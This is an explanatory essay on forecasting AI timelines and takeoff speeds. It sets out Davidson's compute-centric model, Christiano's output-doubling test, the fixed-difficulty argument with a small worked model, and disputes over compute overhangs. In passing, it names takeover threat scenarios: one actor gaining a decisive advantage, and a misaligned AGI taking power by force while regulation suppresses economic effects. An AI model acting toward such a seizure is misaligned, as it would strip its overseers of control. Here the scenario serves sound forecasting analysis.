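# AI timelines and takeoff speeds: does an early arrival of human-level AI mean a fast transition to superintelligence?

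## Two separate questions: when human-level AI arrives and how fast it is surpassed

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach human level. An AI takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do essentially all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

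A short timeline puts human-level AI within a few years, and a long one puts it decades away. A fast or "hard" takeoff lasts months or less, while a slow or "soft" one lasts several years or more. However, CeSIA's *Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, calls a transition over months or years slow and one over days or hours fast, so a six-month takeoff can be called either fast or slow.

Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives practical reasons to care how long takeoff lasts. A faster takeoff leaves less time between clear evidence of danger and the point where nobody can act on it. It also gives AI progress less time to spread around the world, which raises the chance that one actor gains a decisive advantage. If the arrival date helped predict how long takeoff lasts, a forecaster who learned that human-level AI was three years away would also learn something about how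 long the world would then have to adjust.

A model can forecast when human-level AI will arrive without forecasting how fast it will be surpassed. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents such a model. It treats software engineering and research taste (skill at choosing which experiments to run) as a single ability, so its author offers it as a model of timelines only.

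How long a takeoff lasts is also separate from how smooth it is. Capability rises gradually when it passes through useful intermediate systems, each somewhat better than the last, and suddenly when it jumps past them. A gradual takeoff can still be fast. For example, capability could double in a month, again in a week, and again in a day, without any jump. CeSIA uses roughly this pattern to illustrate fast takeoff. Similarly, Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has AI's cognitive capabilities growing rapidly but smoothly from 2026 through 2029. A slow takeoff can also include sudden jumps, with years between surprising breakthroughs.

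### How the two questions came apart

The statistician I. J. Good made claims about both questions in his 1965 paper "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He argued that a machine that surpassed every person at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could build a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. The century ended without one, but later writers kept his argument about the explosion, which doesn't depend on when the first machine is built. Its best-known modern form is the software intelligence explosion, in which AI does AI research and speeds up its own development through better algorithms, without more chips.

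Ray Kurzweil based his forecasts on trends in computing. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he expected human-level AI in 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045, and he kept both dates in a 2024 sequel. The dates are 16 years apart, but his singularity is far more demanding than superintelligence as defined above. By 2045, he expects people to have merged with machines and enormously multiplied their intelligence.

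Eliezer Yudkowsky separated these lines of thought in "Three Major Singularity Schools" (2007). He placed Kurzweil in the school of accelerating change, whose members think they can date future technology from smooth trends. Good belongs to the intelligence explosion school, which argues that smarter minds can build still smarter minds in a feedback loop. The third school, associated with the novelist Vernor Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what happens once minds smarter than ours exist. In Yudkowsky's view, the schools' core ideas are compatible but their strong versions conflict. Someone who trusts the trend can use it to date everything, including what happens after AI passes human level, while the feedback argument is only about how fast AI improves after reaching that level, not when it gets there.

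### Where the clock starts and stops

The classic measure of takeoff speed is the time from AGI to superintelligence. Cotra credits it to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) and finds both endpoints imprecise, because it is hard to say how "super" an intelligence is without naming real-world tasks it should be able to do. A weaker definition of AGI moves the start earlier, which makes the measured takeoff longer even though AI progress is the same.

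Davidson's takeoff begins well before AGI, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, and ends when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that firms would find the necessary changes to their workflows profitable and could make them within a year. "Automate" means that there is also enough computing power to run copies of the AI in place of every worker on those tasks. He concedes that 20% is fairly arbitrary, but a few isolated successes such as driverless cars could meet a 5% threshold, and by 50% AI might already have transformed the economy.

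Davidson estimates the time from the 20% system to AGI by asking how much more effective compute AGI needs. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so one operation with the algorithms of 2025 might be worth ten with those of 2020. His best guess is that AGI needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the 20% system. In the summary that Open Philanthropy published, his median estimate for this transition is three years, with a 10% chance that it takes less than about four months and a 10% chance that it takes more than 20 years. For Bostrom's interval, from AGI to superintelligence, Davidson's best guess is less than a year, mainly because AGI would multiply the research effort on algorithms more than tenfold. His two takeoff estimates, three years and less than one year, therefore cover consecutive periods in the same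 forecast.

The AI Futures Project uses another starting point, the automated coder. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as an AI system so useful that a company developing AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Such a system may still fall short of AGI, because it could replace every programmer but choose experiments badly. The project's end point is an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In August 2026 the project added that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so its takeoff lengths leave out any slowdown that governments might impose.

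People can agree on when each milestone is reached and still disagree about whether the takeoff is fast, because they measure it over different intervals. Suppose AI can automate a fifth of cognitive tasks at the start of 2028, an automated coder arrives at the start of 2030, AGI in the middle of 2031 and superintelligence at the end of that year. Bostrom's interval, from AGI to superintelligence, is six months, which is fast. The AI Futures interval, from the automated coder to superintelligence, is two years. Davidson's interval, from automating a fifth of tasks to AGI, is three and a half years, which is slow.

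### Capability and economic impact

All of these intervals track what AI can do or could readily do. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) proposed a test based on the world economy instead. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He expected a slow takeoff because he thought somebody would build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first, and that version would already change the world a great deal.

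Even a "slow" takeoff would be fast by historical standards. CeSIA quotes Christiano comparing it to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. By Davidson's figures, world output recently took about 19 years to double. He restates the test as the ratio of one doubling time to the next, and calls a ratio of four or more fast and two or less slow. The doublings since 1913 all had ratios below two, and the four before that, back to 1100, had ratios between two and three. Doubling times of 24, eight, two and one years would include a ratio of four, from eight years to two. Davidson's best guess has a couple of ratios of three or four before growth settles down.

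Christiano describes slow takeoff as the view that AI will have a larger and earlier impact on the world. Yudkowsky calls this framing disingenuous. He expects economic growth to stay near 5% a year until a sudden end. In that case, output would provide no advance sign of the change and may never double within a single year.

The test can also class a takeoff as fast when the technology improves steadily over years, as the post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out. The post splits the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else. A reply beneath it, evidently from Christiano, gives the borderline for the simplest case, where AI output just adds to human output: if AI output triples every year, the economy barely passes the test for slow takeoff. If AI output instead grows fivefold a year and human output stays at 100, AI output takes more than four years to rise from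 a thousandth of human output to parity. But the first one-year doubling of total output comes as AI output goes from about 33 to 167, taking the total from 133 to 267, and the total rose by only a third over the four years before that. Christiano's test therefore classes this takeoff as fast, although a measure that ran from AI's first thousandth to parity would class it as slow.

In the same reply, the writer raises his probability of a fast takeoff on this test from 30% to between 40 and 50%, with most of that probability on cases near the boundary between fast and slow. He expects some ways of valuing output to show a fast takeoff and other plausible ways to show a slow one. Because the test's result depends on how output is valued, it is weak evidence about how much time people will have to react.

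Davidson distinguishes a capabilities takeoff, which concerns how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence, from an impact takeoff, which concerns how quickly their effect on the world goes from significant to transformative. A fast capabilities takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can be faster than the other. Regulation and safety concerns could keep advanced AI out of the economy, and if those obstacles eased only over decades, impact would lag far behind capability. The impact takeoff would be the faster one if regulation suppressed nearly all economic effects until a misaligned AGI took power by force.

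Physical equipment is another reason for the gap. In the Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AGIs, with no additional machines or buildings, would raise output about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. Cotra prefers to track physical technology. She asks how many years of progress at the old human pace each calendar year would bring once AI does all of scientists' intellectual work. On the fast view she describes, AI becomes unfathomably superhuman within months while batteries and spacecraft barely improve, and then centuries' worth of engineering progress happens in months or less. She suspects that many people who are relaxed about AI risk expect AGI very soon but large effects on the physical world very late.

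### Who holds which combination

Every combination of arrival date and takeoff speed has had serious proponents. The standard reference for an early date and a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues in which the milestones from superhuman coder to superintelligence fall within months of each other. Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when writing began. That median had moved later by publication, though the team still considered the scenario's year one of the most likely.

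| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | *AI 2027* (2025): superhuman coder to superintelligence within months, in 2027 | Kurzweil (2024): human-level AI in 2029, singularity in 2045 |
| **Long timeline** | Davidson (2023): median for AGI 2043, superintelligence less than a year later | Christiano (2018): a four-year doubling of output before a one-year doubling; in his later reply, transformative AI most likely in the 2030s |

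The entries measure takeoff in different ways. Kurzweil's takeoff looks slow partly because his end point is so distant. Davidson's looks fast because the table starts his figure at AGI and omits the three years before it. Christiano's entry fits the least well, because a date in the 2030s was one to two decades away when he wrote and he measures output rather than capability.

### Three meanings of "linked"

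The claim that early arrival and fast takeoff are linked could be about logic, correlation or cause, and the evidence for each is different.

An early arrival of human-level AI would logically imply a fast takeoff if no coherent future combined an early arrival with a slow takeoff. Kurzweil's forecast in the table combines the two, and it is coherent even if it turns out to be wrong. The arrival date strictly implies something about takeoff speed only when a forecaster holds the date of superintelligence fixed. If that date is 2035, moving AGI from 2034 to 2028 lengthens the takeoff from one year to seven, so an earlier arrival means a slower transition.

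A weaker claim is that early arrival and fast takeoff are correlated across the futures a forecaster finds plausible, perhaps because a third factor drives both. The leading candidate is AGI difficulty, the total research progress or computation needed to reach human-level AI from today. In Davidson's model, easier AGI means, in expectation, both an earlier arrival and faster progress from the 20% system to AGI. Cotra likewise expects slower takeoffs to go with longer timelines to automated science. If the correlation holds, a forecaster could use evidence about one to revise their estimate of the other, though there would be many exceptions.

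The causal claim is about what happens if somebody changes the date AGI arrives. A government that delays AGI by five years changes how many chips exist when it arrives and who owns them, but not how hard AGI is to build. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a causal argument of this kind in 2023, when he favored short timelines with a slow takeoff. He argued that reaching AGI sooner would leave less of a compute overhang, meaning computing power that people could quickly put to use once a capable AI exists. If he is right, hastening AGI slows the takeoff, even though forecasts with earlier dates also tend to predict faster takeoffs.

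Takeoff speed can also affect when AGI arrives. Davidson notes that if the requirements for training AGI stay fixed, a faster takeoff means a later AGI, because the weaker systems that come before it do less to speed up research. So his report links fast takeoff to early AGI when difficulty varies, but to late AGI when difficulty is held constant. The first correlation is useful to a forecaster who learns that AGI looks easier than expected, but it may mislead a legislator deciding whether to delay large training runs about whether the delay would make takeoff faster or slower.

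## The argument from difficulty, which points both ways

The two opposite links in Davidson's report come from two separate arguments about difficulty. He gives both in a post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), and thinks they hold even for readers who reject his way of modelling AI progress.

### Easy AGI comes soon and leaves little room for a slow takeoff

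The gap between the first widely useful AI and AGI can't be larger than the whole distance from today's AI to AGI. If AGI is easy to build, that whole distance is short, so developers cross the gap quickly and AGI arrives soon, after a fast takeoff. If AGI is hard to build, it arrives late, but the speed of its takeoff is less certain because the gap could be wide or narrow.

Davidson thinks this gap, which he measures from the 20% system to AGI, is probably the biggest single influence on takeoff speed. His median estimate is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take about 10^36 operations. If he lowers that to about 10^31, his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year rises from about 25% to 40%, and of one shorter than three years from about 50% to 70%. His estimates move in the direction the argument implies, but even with the lower training requirement he leaves about a 30%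 chance of a takeoff longer than three years.

The argument is stronger for very long takeoffs. Davidson finds it hard to get a takeoff of more than ten years from his model unless AGI would have needed at least 10^38 operations with 2020 algorithms. AI was already improving fast when he wrote, and he expected it to improve faster once it could automate 20% of cognitive tasks. If ten years at that pace weren't enough to reach AGI, AGI would have to be far harder to build than the 20% system. He also thought the 20% system was a long way off, because the AI of early 2023 probably couldn't readily automate even 1% of tasks. A takeoff of more than ten years would therefore mean that AGI is very hard to build, and so will probably arrive late.

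Whether takeoff is shorter depends heavily on how wide the gap is, and the evidence on that is mixed. One reason to expect a narrow gap is that human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. Davidson suggests that chimpanzees might still not manage 20% of human tasks, even if evolution had optimized them for the work. Training an AI model three times larger, with data to match, takes about ten times as much computation, far less than his best guess of 10,000 times for the gap. Another reason is that the tasks within a job are hard to separate. Firms usually take decades to reorganize work so that machines can do part of it. If AI improves too quickly for that, an AI that can take over a fifth of a job may need to be nearly as capable as one that can take over the whole job.

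The main reason to expect a wide gap is that AI may be much better at some tasks than at others. It has an advantage where training data is plentiful, answers are easy to check and mistakes do little harm. Davidson estimates that people may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, with methods that came nowhere near automating the rest. AI could similarly do a fifth of today's tasks and still be far from AGI. As he notes, the comparison with chimpanzees leaves out this possibility because it places intelligence on a single scale. That makes it weak evidence for a narrow gap.

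### At a fixed difficulty, a slower takeoff brings AGI forward

The opposite argument compares two worlds in which AGI is equally hard to build. A 2022 post, *For every choice of AGI difficulty, conditioning on gradual take-off implies shorter timelines*, makes this argument and credits it to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and to Christiano. The post recommends "gradual" and "sudden" over "slow" and "fast", which readers easily confuse with long and short timelines. It uses Christiano's test based on world output and offers another version based on some measure of AI capabilities.

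In a gradual takeoff, AI does valuable work for years before AGI. It speeds up AI research and attracts money, talent and chips to the field. As it replaces workers elsewhere, some of them can also move into AI development. In a sudden takeoff, AI isn't worth much until it crosses some threshold, so researchers have to do nearly all the work of reaching AGI without its help, which takes longer.

A graph of the rate of research progress against time shows the same point. The area under the line is the total progress made. AGI requires the same total in both worlds, so it arrives later in the world with the lower line.

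*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates a sudden, or "fast", takeoff with a single insight that turns AI from a brute-force pattern matcher into something truly intelligent. In the essay's comparison of the two takeoff curves, the "slow" one is higher at every point, so in a sense the slow takeoff is faster. But this depends on when the insight comes. If researchers found it next year, the "fast" curve would jump above the "slow" one while the slow one was still climbing.

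### A worked example

Both arguments fit in a small model. Suppose AGI needs D units of research progress, and people supply one unit a year. Once progress reaches H, AI is useful enough to triple the rate. People take H years to reach that point, and the remaining D − H units take a third of a year each:

Years to AGI = H + (D − H)/3

The second term, (D − H)/3, is the time during which AI helps with the research. It represents the length of takeoff, from the first useful AI to AGI.

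| Difficulty of AGI (D) | Progress at which AI becomes useful (H) | Years to AGI | Years with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 9 | 9.3 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 4 | 4.3 | 0.3 |

An earlier AGI can mean either a faster or a slower takeoff, depending on why it comes early. If AI becomes useful at four units (H = 4) and AGI needs five units instead of ten, AGI arrives after 4.3 years instead of six, and takeoff shrinks from two years to four months. If AGI needs ten units (D = 10) and AI becomes useful at four units instead of nine, AGI arrives after six years instead of 9.3, but takeoff grows from four months to two years.

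Let L be the length of takeoff in years. If the difficulty D is fixed, AGI arrives in D − 2L years, so each extra year of takeoff brings AGI two years closer, because AI and people together do three years' work in that year. (In Davidson's much larger model, shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by three.) If H is fixed instead, AGI arrives in H + L years, so each extra year of takeoff delays it by a year.

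A sudden tripling probably overstates how much early AI would speed up AI research. Davidson guesses, conservatively, that by the time AI can readily automate 20% of the general economy's cognitive tasks, it will speed up AI research by a factor of about 1.3, and that this factor will grow as AI takes over more of the work. If the factor stayed at 1.3, an AGI of difficulty 10 would arrive after 8.6 years with H at 4 and after 9.8 years with H at 9. The gradual world would still reach AGI first, but by a little over one year instead of more than three.

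### What a forecaster is unsure about

Early AGI goes with fast takeoff for someone who knows H but not D, and with slow takeoff for someone who knows D but not H. Most forecasters know neither, so the overall correlation depends on how large the two uncertainties are relative to each other. In the small model, if D and H vary independently, early AGI goes with fast takeoff when the variance of D is more than twice the variance of H.

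For example, suppose D is equally likely to be 5 or 10, and H is equally likely to be 2 or 4, which gives four possible futures. AGI arrives after 3, 4.3, 4.7 or 6 years, and the takeoffs last 1, 0.3, 2.7 and 2 years respectively. The two futures with the earliest AGI have the two shortest takeoffs. But the correlation is loose, because the future with the earliest AGI has a longer takeoff than the one with the second earliest.

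It isn't obvious that D and H should vary independently, though. A forecaster might instead treat the gap between useful AI and AGI as the separate unknown. If useful AI then turns out to be harder than expected, AGI becomes harder by the same amount, so it arrives later but takeoff lasts just as long. Only the gap changes the length of takeoff, and a narrower gap makes AGI arrive earlier and takeoff go faster. With the unknowns divided this way, uncertainty about H no longer links early arrival to slow takeoff.

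This second way of thinking is natural for people watching AI progress from the present, who can see roughly how useful AI is now but not how far away AGI is. If they expect a gradual takeoff, they expect AI to do a great deal of valuable work for years before AGI, so as long as it hasn't begun to, they can conclude that AGI is still years off. If they expect a sudden takeoff, they can't draw that conclusion. So if they become convinced that takeoff will be gradual, they should usually expect AGI later. This is compatible with the fixed-difficulty argument. Useful early AI speeds up the arrival of AGI, and people who think it must come first can still take its absence so far as evidence that AGI is further away.

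It also explains how two people can agree that a slow takeoff and AGI within a few years are hard to combine and still draw opposite conclusions. Someone confident that takeoff will be slow will doubt the early date, while someone confident of the early date will doubt that takeoff will be slow.

### Objections to the fixed-difficulty claim

The 2022 post originally had a bolder title, "Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines", and qualified its claim with "all else being equal". In the comments, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes called the title very misleading. He argued that one person can consistently expect a sudden takeoff next week while another expects a gradual one between 2150 and 2200, because they disagree about how hard AGI is. He also found "all else being equal" hard to interpret, since any two worlds with different takeoffs differ in many other ways. He asked whether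 the comparison should hold fixed the total research effort, the human research effort, or the rules by which people decide where to put resources.

In the small model, D is the total research done by people and AI together, and the post's result depends on holding it fixed. If total human effort were held fixed instead, the result would disappear, because people supply one unit a year and AGI would arrive on the same date in both worlds. Byrnes accepted the claim once it specified a fixed AGI difficulty, and the author changed the post's title.

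Another commenter argued that holding the difficulty fixed isn't enough, because the post also assumes, without saying so, that AGI would arrive in the same year in both worlds if early AI gave no help. Under that assumption, help can only make AGI arrive earlier in the gradual world. The commenter instead supposes that, without such help, an AI half as difficult to build as AGI would arrive in year 20 in both worlds. AGI would follow immediately in the sudden world, but not until year 30 in the gradual one. If help from still earlier systems then moves the gradual world's half-difficult AI up to year 10 and its AGI up to year 25, the gradual world still gets AGI five years after the sudden one.

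The numbers are chosen to give this result. The help brings the half-difficult AI forward by ten years but AGI by only five. If it brought both forward by ten, the two worlds would tie. Difficulty also may not stay fixed. If the half-difficult AI leaves half the research still to do, that half is completed instantly in the sudden world. Either the remaining research was easier than stated, or something made research enormously faster.

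The possibility of much faster research supports the commenter's wider point. Suppose D is 10 and H is 5 in two worlds, but AI triples the rate of research in one and multiplies it by 30 in the other. In the first world, AGI arrives after 6.7 years and takeoff lasts 20 months. In the second, AGI arrives after 5.2 years and takeoff lasts two months, so the world with the faster takeoff gets AGI first even though the difficulty is the same. The fixed-difficulty claim therefore holds when takeoffs differ because AI becomes useful earlier or later, but fails when they differ because of how much AI speeds up research once it is useful. Uncertainty about the size of that speed-up makes early AGI go with fast takeoff.

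Stefan Schubert, another commenter, proposed a simpler counterexample. Suppose a sudden takeoff produces AGI tomorrow. No timeline could be much shorter, and a gradual takeoff couldn't produce AGI that soon. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the two cases differ in how hard AGI is to build. If AGI can arrive tomorrow, people already know enough to build it, whereas a gradual takeoff would be gradual partly because they don't.

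Shah's reply works in the small model. One day of research is about 0.003 units, and if that is all AGI needs, then AGI is at most a day away and takeoff lasts at most a day, wherever H is. A takeoff that lasts years needs a larger D. Schubert's case is therefore an extreme example of easy AGI coming soon and fast, and it doesn't compare two takeoffs at the same difficulty. The commenter with the half-difficult AI thought that Schubert has a counterexample if the impossibility of a gradual takeoff counts as a "long" timeline, but doesn't really have one if it makes the comparison indeterminate.

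Schubert also asked about a passage in the post which says that a person can consistently expect both a gradual takeoff and long timelines if they think small improvements in AI are hard. The author replied that a sudden takeoff is impossible in such a world, so a gradual one still comes sooner because the sudden one never comes. The author also admitted to using "long" to mean both long by most people's standards and longer than in the alternative takeoff. The reply keeps the claim true in a world where small improvements are hard, but only by comparing a real date with one that can't happen, so it is no reason to expect AGI early in that world.

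Two other commenters doubted that the claim was very informative. One restated it as the point that, for any given level of AI difficulty, faster growth before takeoff means shorter timelines. This is true because covering a fixed distance at a higher average speed takes less time. The other agreed and thought the original wording shifted between this trivial reading and a more interesting one that may be false. The more interesting reading depends on whether a gradual takeoff really produces systems that speed up research, and by how much.

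One of the last commenters on the post disputes that factual part, arguing that even at a fixed difficulty, gradual takeoff won't shorten timelines if investment is already saturated in the sudden world, meaning that developers couldn't make good use of more resources. Nobody there answered this. In the small model, the objection would mean that useful AI multiplies the rate of research by one, so an AGI of difficulty 10 takes ten years whether H is 4 or 9.

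The objection is logically correct, but its condition is hard to meet. Investors in the sudden world would have to spend all the field could absorb before AI had earned much. Even if more money wouldn't help, AI that does research could still speed up progress, so the objection removes the whole effect only if extra AI labor is useless too.

Davidson's figures suggest that investors would want to spend more once AI was useful. He estimated that research spending in 2023 was about $100 billion for hardware and $20 billion for AI software, and that AI able to readily automate a fifth of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. But he also lists reasons why extra money might not speed up progress much. New researchers can take years to reach the cutting edge, larger teams duplicate each other's work, and the supply chain for AI chips is hard to expand. So the fixed-difficulty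 effect is probably real, but smaller than the dollar figures alone would suggest.

A commenter also questions how soon gradual progress would produce revenue. Firms need time to fit AI into their work, and a developer that expects a much better model within months may not think it worth selling the current one. Research could then speed up with little visible effect on the economy. This weakens the part of the argument that depends on profits and investment, but not the part about AI helping researchers directly.

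### Neither argument reaches past AGI

Both arguments are about the approach to AGI. The small model stops when progress reaches D, and neither D nor H determines how much more research superintelligence needs or how fast AI would do it. Suppose superintelligence needs ten more units. In all three cases in the table, the transition takes six months if AGI raises the rate to 20 units a year and 3.3 years if the rate stays at three. The transition can therefore be fast after a slow approach, or slow after a fast one if researchers need a new method to go beyond human level.

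Both arguments need another premise to support a conclusion about the time from AGI to superintelligence. Davidson relies mainly on the huge amount of AI labor that would be available for AI research once AGI exists. That labor is a reason to expect a fast transition whether AGI is easy or hard to build, so it doesn't link the speed of the transition to when AGI arrives.

An early arrival of AGI would suggest a fast transition if whatever makes AGI easy also makes superintelligence easy. If developers reached human level easily by scaling up one simple method, more scaling might take them well past it just as easily. But AGI might also be easy because AI can learn so much from what people have written, and that would help less with abilities that no person has. Knowing that AGI is easy is therefore weaker evidence about the transition after AGI than about the approach to it. The arrival date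 could still matter because it affects how many chips exist to run AGI when it arrives, and so how much AI labor is available for research.

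## Computing power, feedback loops and institutions at the time of arrival

Suppose AGI could arrive in 2028 or in 2040, depending on how hard people work to build it. Chips, algorithms, companies and laws would be different in 2040 than in 2028, and any of these differences could change how fast AI improves after AGI. If so, a company or government could try to control takeoff speed by speeding up or delaying AGI.

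In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman argues that an early AGI would leave a smaller compute overhang. He writes that many people at OpenAI consider short timelines with a slow takeoff safer than the other three combinations of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoff. He expects that developers will find it easier to coordinate if AGI comes early, and that a slow takeoff will give people more time to learn by experiment how to make AI safe. Even if the transition starts slowly, he expects its final stages to go quickly.

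A late AGI with an equally slow takeoff would be safer still, because people would have more time before takeoff and just as much during it. The case for hurrying therefore depends on a slow takeoff being less likely when AGI comes late.

### Three sources of extra computing power

Writers disagree about whether the computing power in an overhang would come from new spending on chips, from chips that were ready before the software was, or from better algorithms that get more out of the same chips. The arrival date affects each source differently.

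One reader of Altman's post objected that an early AGI would clearly have a large overhang, in the sense of room to spend more on computing power, because developers would reach AGI before they had pushed their use of it to the limit. Suppose they train the first AGI on 1% of the world's suitable chips. If they could outbid everyone else, they could then use up to 100 times as many without waiting for a new factory. If AI already used half of the chips, they could only double their share. In this sense of "overhang", an early AGI leads to a faster takeoff, the opposite of Altman's claim.

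Developers have used up much of this room since he wrote. An author's comment added later to *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety* puts the computing deals that OpenAI secured in 2025 at up to $1.5 trillion. For comparison, the Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or tens of billions in today's money. The deals are commitments rather than money spent, and much of the computing power will serve customers instead of training new models. Even so, a company that has promised that much can't multiply it by 100 when AGI arrives. An AGI built in the late 2020s would leave less room for a sudden jump in spending than one built in 2023.

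Another reader took Altman to mean chips that are ready before the software. If people stopped working on AGI for ten years, chips would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop when somebody built it. For example, if the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, a system that needs $3.2 billion worth of chips today would need $100 million worth in ten years. Its developers could then afford many more copies, or quickly train something larger.

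Altman's claim requires this overhang to grow with delay, but it grows only if hardware improves while software doesn't. If researchers work on AGI for the whole ten years, they presumably need most of the computing power they have at the end, or they would have succeeded sooner. So a long timeline doesn't by itself create an overhang. One develops if people stop AGI research and later restart it, or if AGI depends on an insight that more computing power can't replace.

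The remaining possibility is that better algorithms supply the extra power. The first AGI will probably use its chips inefficiently, and the gap between its algorithms and the best possible ones limits how far AI can improve without new hardware. The reader who had objected to Altman thought it straightforward that an early AGI leaves a smaller overhang in this sense, probably because it has to use the smaller computers of its day. Suppose the best possible algorithms could train an AGI with 10^24 operations. If the first AGI takes 10^27, algorithms can still improve a thousandfold. If it comes later, on bigger computers, and takes 10^29, they can improve a hundred-thousandfold.

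But an early AGI could also leave the larger gap. Developers in a hurry may reach AGI by buying more chips instead of waiting for better algorithms, and their AGI would then need more computation than a later, more carefully designed one.

| Source of extra computing power | Larger if AGI comes | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New spending on chips | Early | Developers are still spending far less than they could |
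| Chips that were ready before the software | Late | Hardware improves while AGI research stops or lacks an insight |
| Better algorithms on the same chips | Late, if a later AGI takes more computation | Developers don't reach an early AGI by using far more chips |

Altman's claim also assumes that chips accumulate at about the same pace whether or not developers hurry. If so, fewer chips will exist when AGI arrives early. But developers who hurry also pay for more chips. Altman later sought money for chip manufacturing, which undercuts his argument, according to the post on his chip ambitions. A reader of his 2023 essay suspected that he was using the argument to rationalize what he wanted to do anyway.

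The investment affects whether his argument is sound, though his motives do not. If a rush to build AGI by 2030 makes companies buy the chips they would otherwise have bought by 2035, about as many chips will be available to an early AGI as to a late one, and hurrying will not reduce the overhang. With commitments on the scale of OpenAI's, much of the growth in AI hardware results from the rush, so the assumption that hardware grows independently of it is harder to defend now than in early 2023.

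### A late AI that needs little hardware

Having chips ready before the software is matters most if researchers find a kind of AI that needs far less computing power than today's. Steven Byrnes expects such a discovery. He doubts that large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT, will ever reach AGI. In 2025 he guessed that a different approach would probably get there in five to 25 years. He expected it to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence within two years, and possibly within a single training run.

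Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer part of the brain. It has about 100 million similar units, and he thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. With that one design, people invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. The design also has to fit in a genome of about 25,000 genes, which specify the rest of the body too. He infers that a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm exists and that nobody has found it yet.

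Byrnes guesses that this algorithm could train and run a human-level AI on something like a single gaming graphics card, with a thousandth of the computation that developers used for leading language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, so a thousandth is 2 × 10^22. In 2025, 3 × 10^23 operations, perhaps roughly what a human brain performs in a lifetime, cost about $200,000. At that price, Byrnes's training run would cost about $13,000, and he expects tens of thousands of groups around the world could do one.

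Byrnes also expects that getting from the first impressive version to superintelligence will take very little work, perhaps 30 person-years or less, compared with the millions of person-years he finds in *AI 2027*. Language models became useful early because they imitate what people have written. He thinks the new kind of AI would instead resemble AlphaZero, which taught itself Go from scratch by playing against itself. This new AI would have to reach human-level understanding before it could do anything that language models couldn't, and the same process would soon take it past that level. The takeoff would be fast even if AI did nothing to improve itself, because the remaining steps would be easy for people.

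Critics reply that a weaker, less efficient version of the method would come first. Somebody with a large data center could probably use it to automate big parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also make it useful sooner by combining it with language models. And even a simple idea can take years to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of today's language models, but researchers needed many years to get them this far.

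Another objection is that evolution improves brains through small changes that each have to be useful, so the human brain may combine about 20 separate innovations. Researchers who found only some of them might get a human-level AI that was very expensive to run. However, one innovation could supply most of the value, and people who copy a finished machine part by part may find that nothing works until they add the last part.

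Much of the disagreement is about how inefficiently the first working version would use computation. One critic expects that, once AI matches the best people, each tenfold increase in computation will raise its ability by about 1.2 standard deviations of human ability. Getting three standard deviations beyond the best human would then take about 300 times as much computation. If Byrnes is right about the $13,000 run, that step would cost about $4 million, and many companies could pay for it the same week. The critic thinks the first version to match top experts might need 1,000 times the computation of a human lifetime. Training it would then cost about $200 million, and going three standard deviations further would cost about $60 billion unless the algorithms improved. Such a takeoff could still be quick by historical standards, but only a few companies could afford it and other people would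 see it coming.

The gaming card may also have too little memory. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing one byte for each would take thousands of times the card's memory. This is weak evidence, because nobody knows whether an artificial system would need to store a number for every connection. A new method might also run badly on today's chips, in which case existing data centers would help little and the overhang would be much smaller.

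If Byrnes's scenario is plausible, it weakens the link between easy AGI and fast takeoff. A forecaster might think that either language models will reach AGI soon and fairly gradually, or they will stall and another method will produce a sudden takeoff much later. That forecaster would associate late AGI with fast takeoff. But this correlation doesn't support Altman's advice. Developing language models faster wouldn't slow a takeoff that depends on a different method, and if one gaming card is enough for that method, the world already has far more hardware than it needs.

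### Three feedback loops

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, reaches the opposite conclusion from Altman. Its *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which it describes as a rough research note, compares worlds in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Forethought expects the fastest takeoff in the 2027 world and the slowest in the 2045 world. One reason is the argument from difficulty, and the other concerns the ways AI can speed up its own development.

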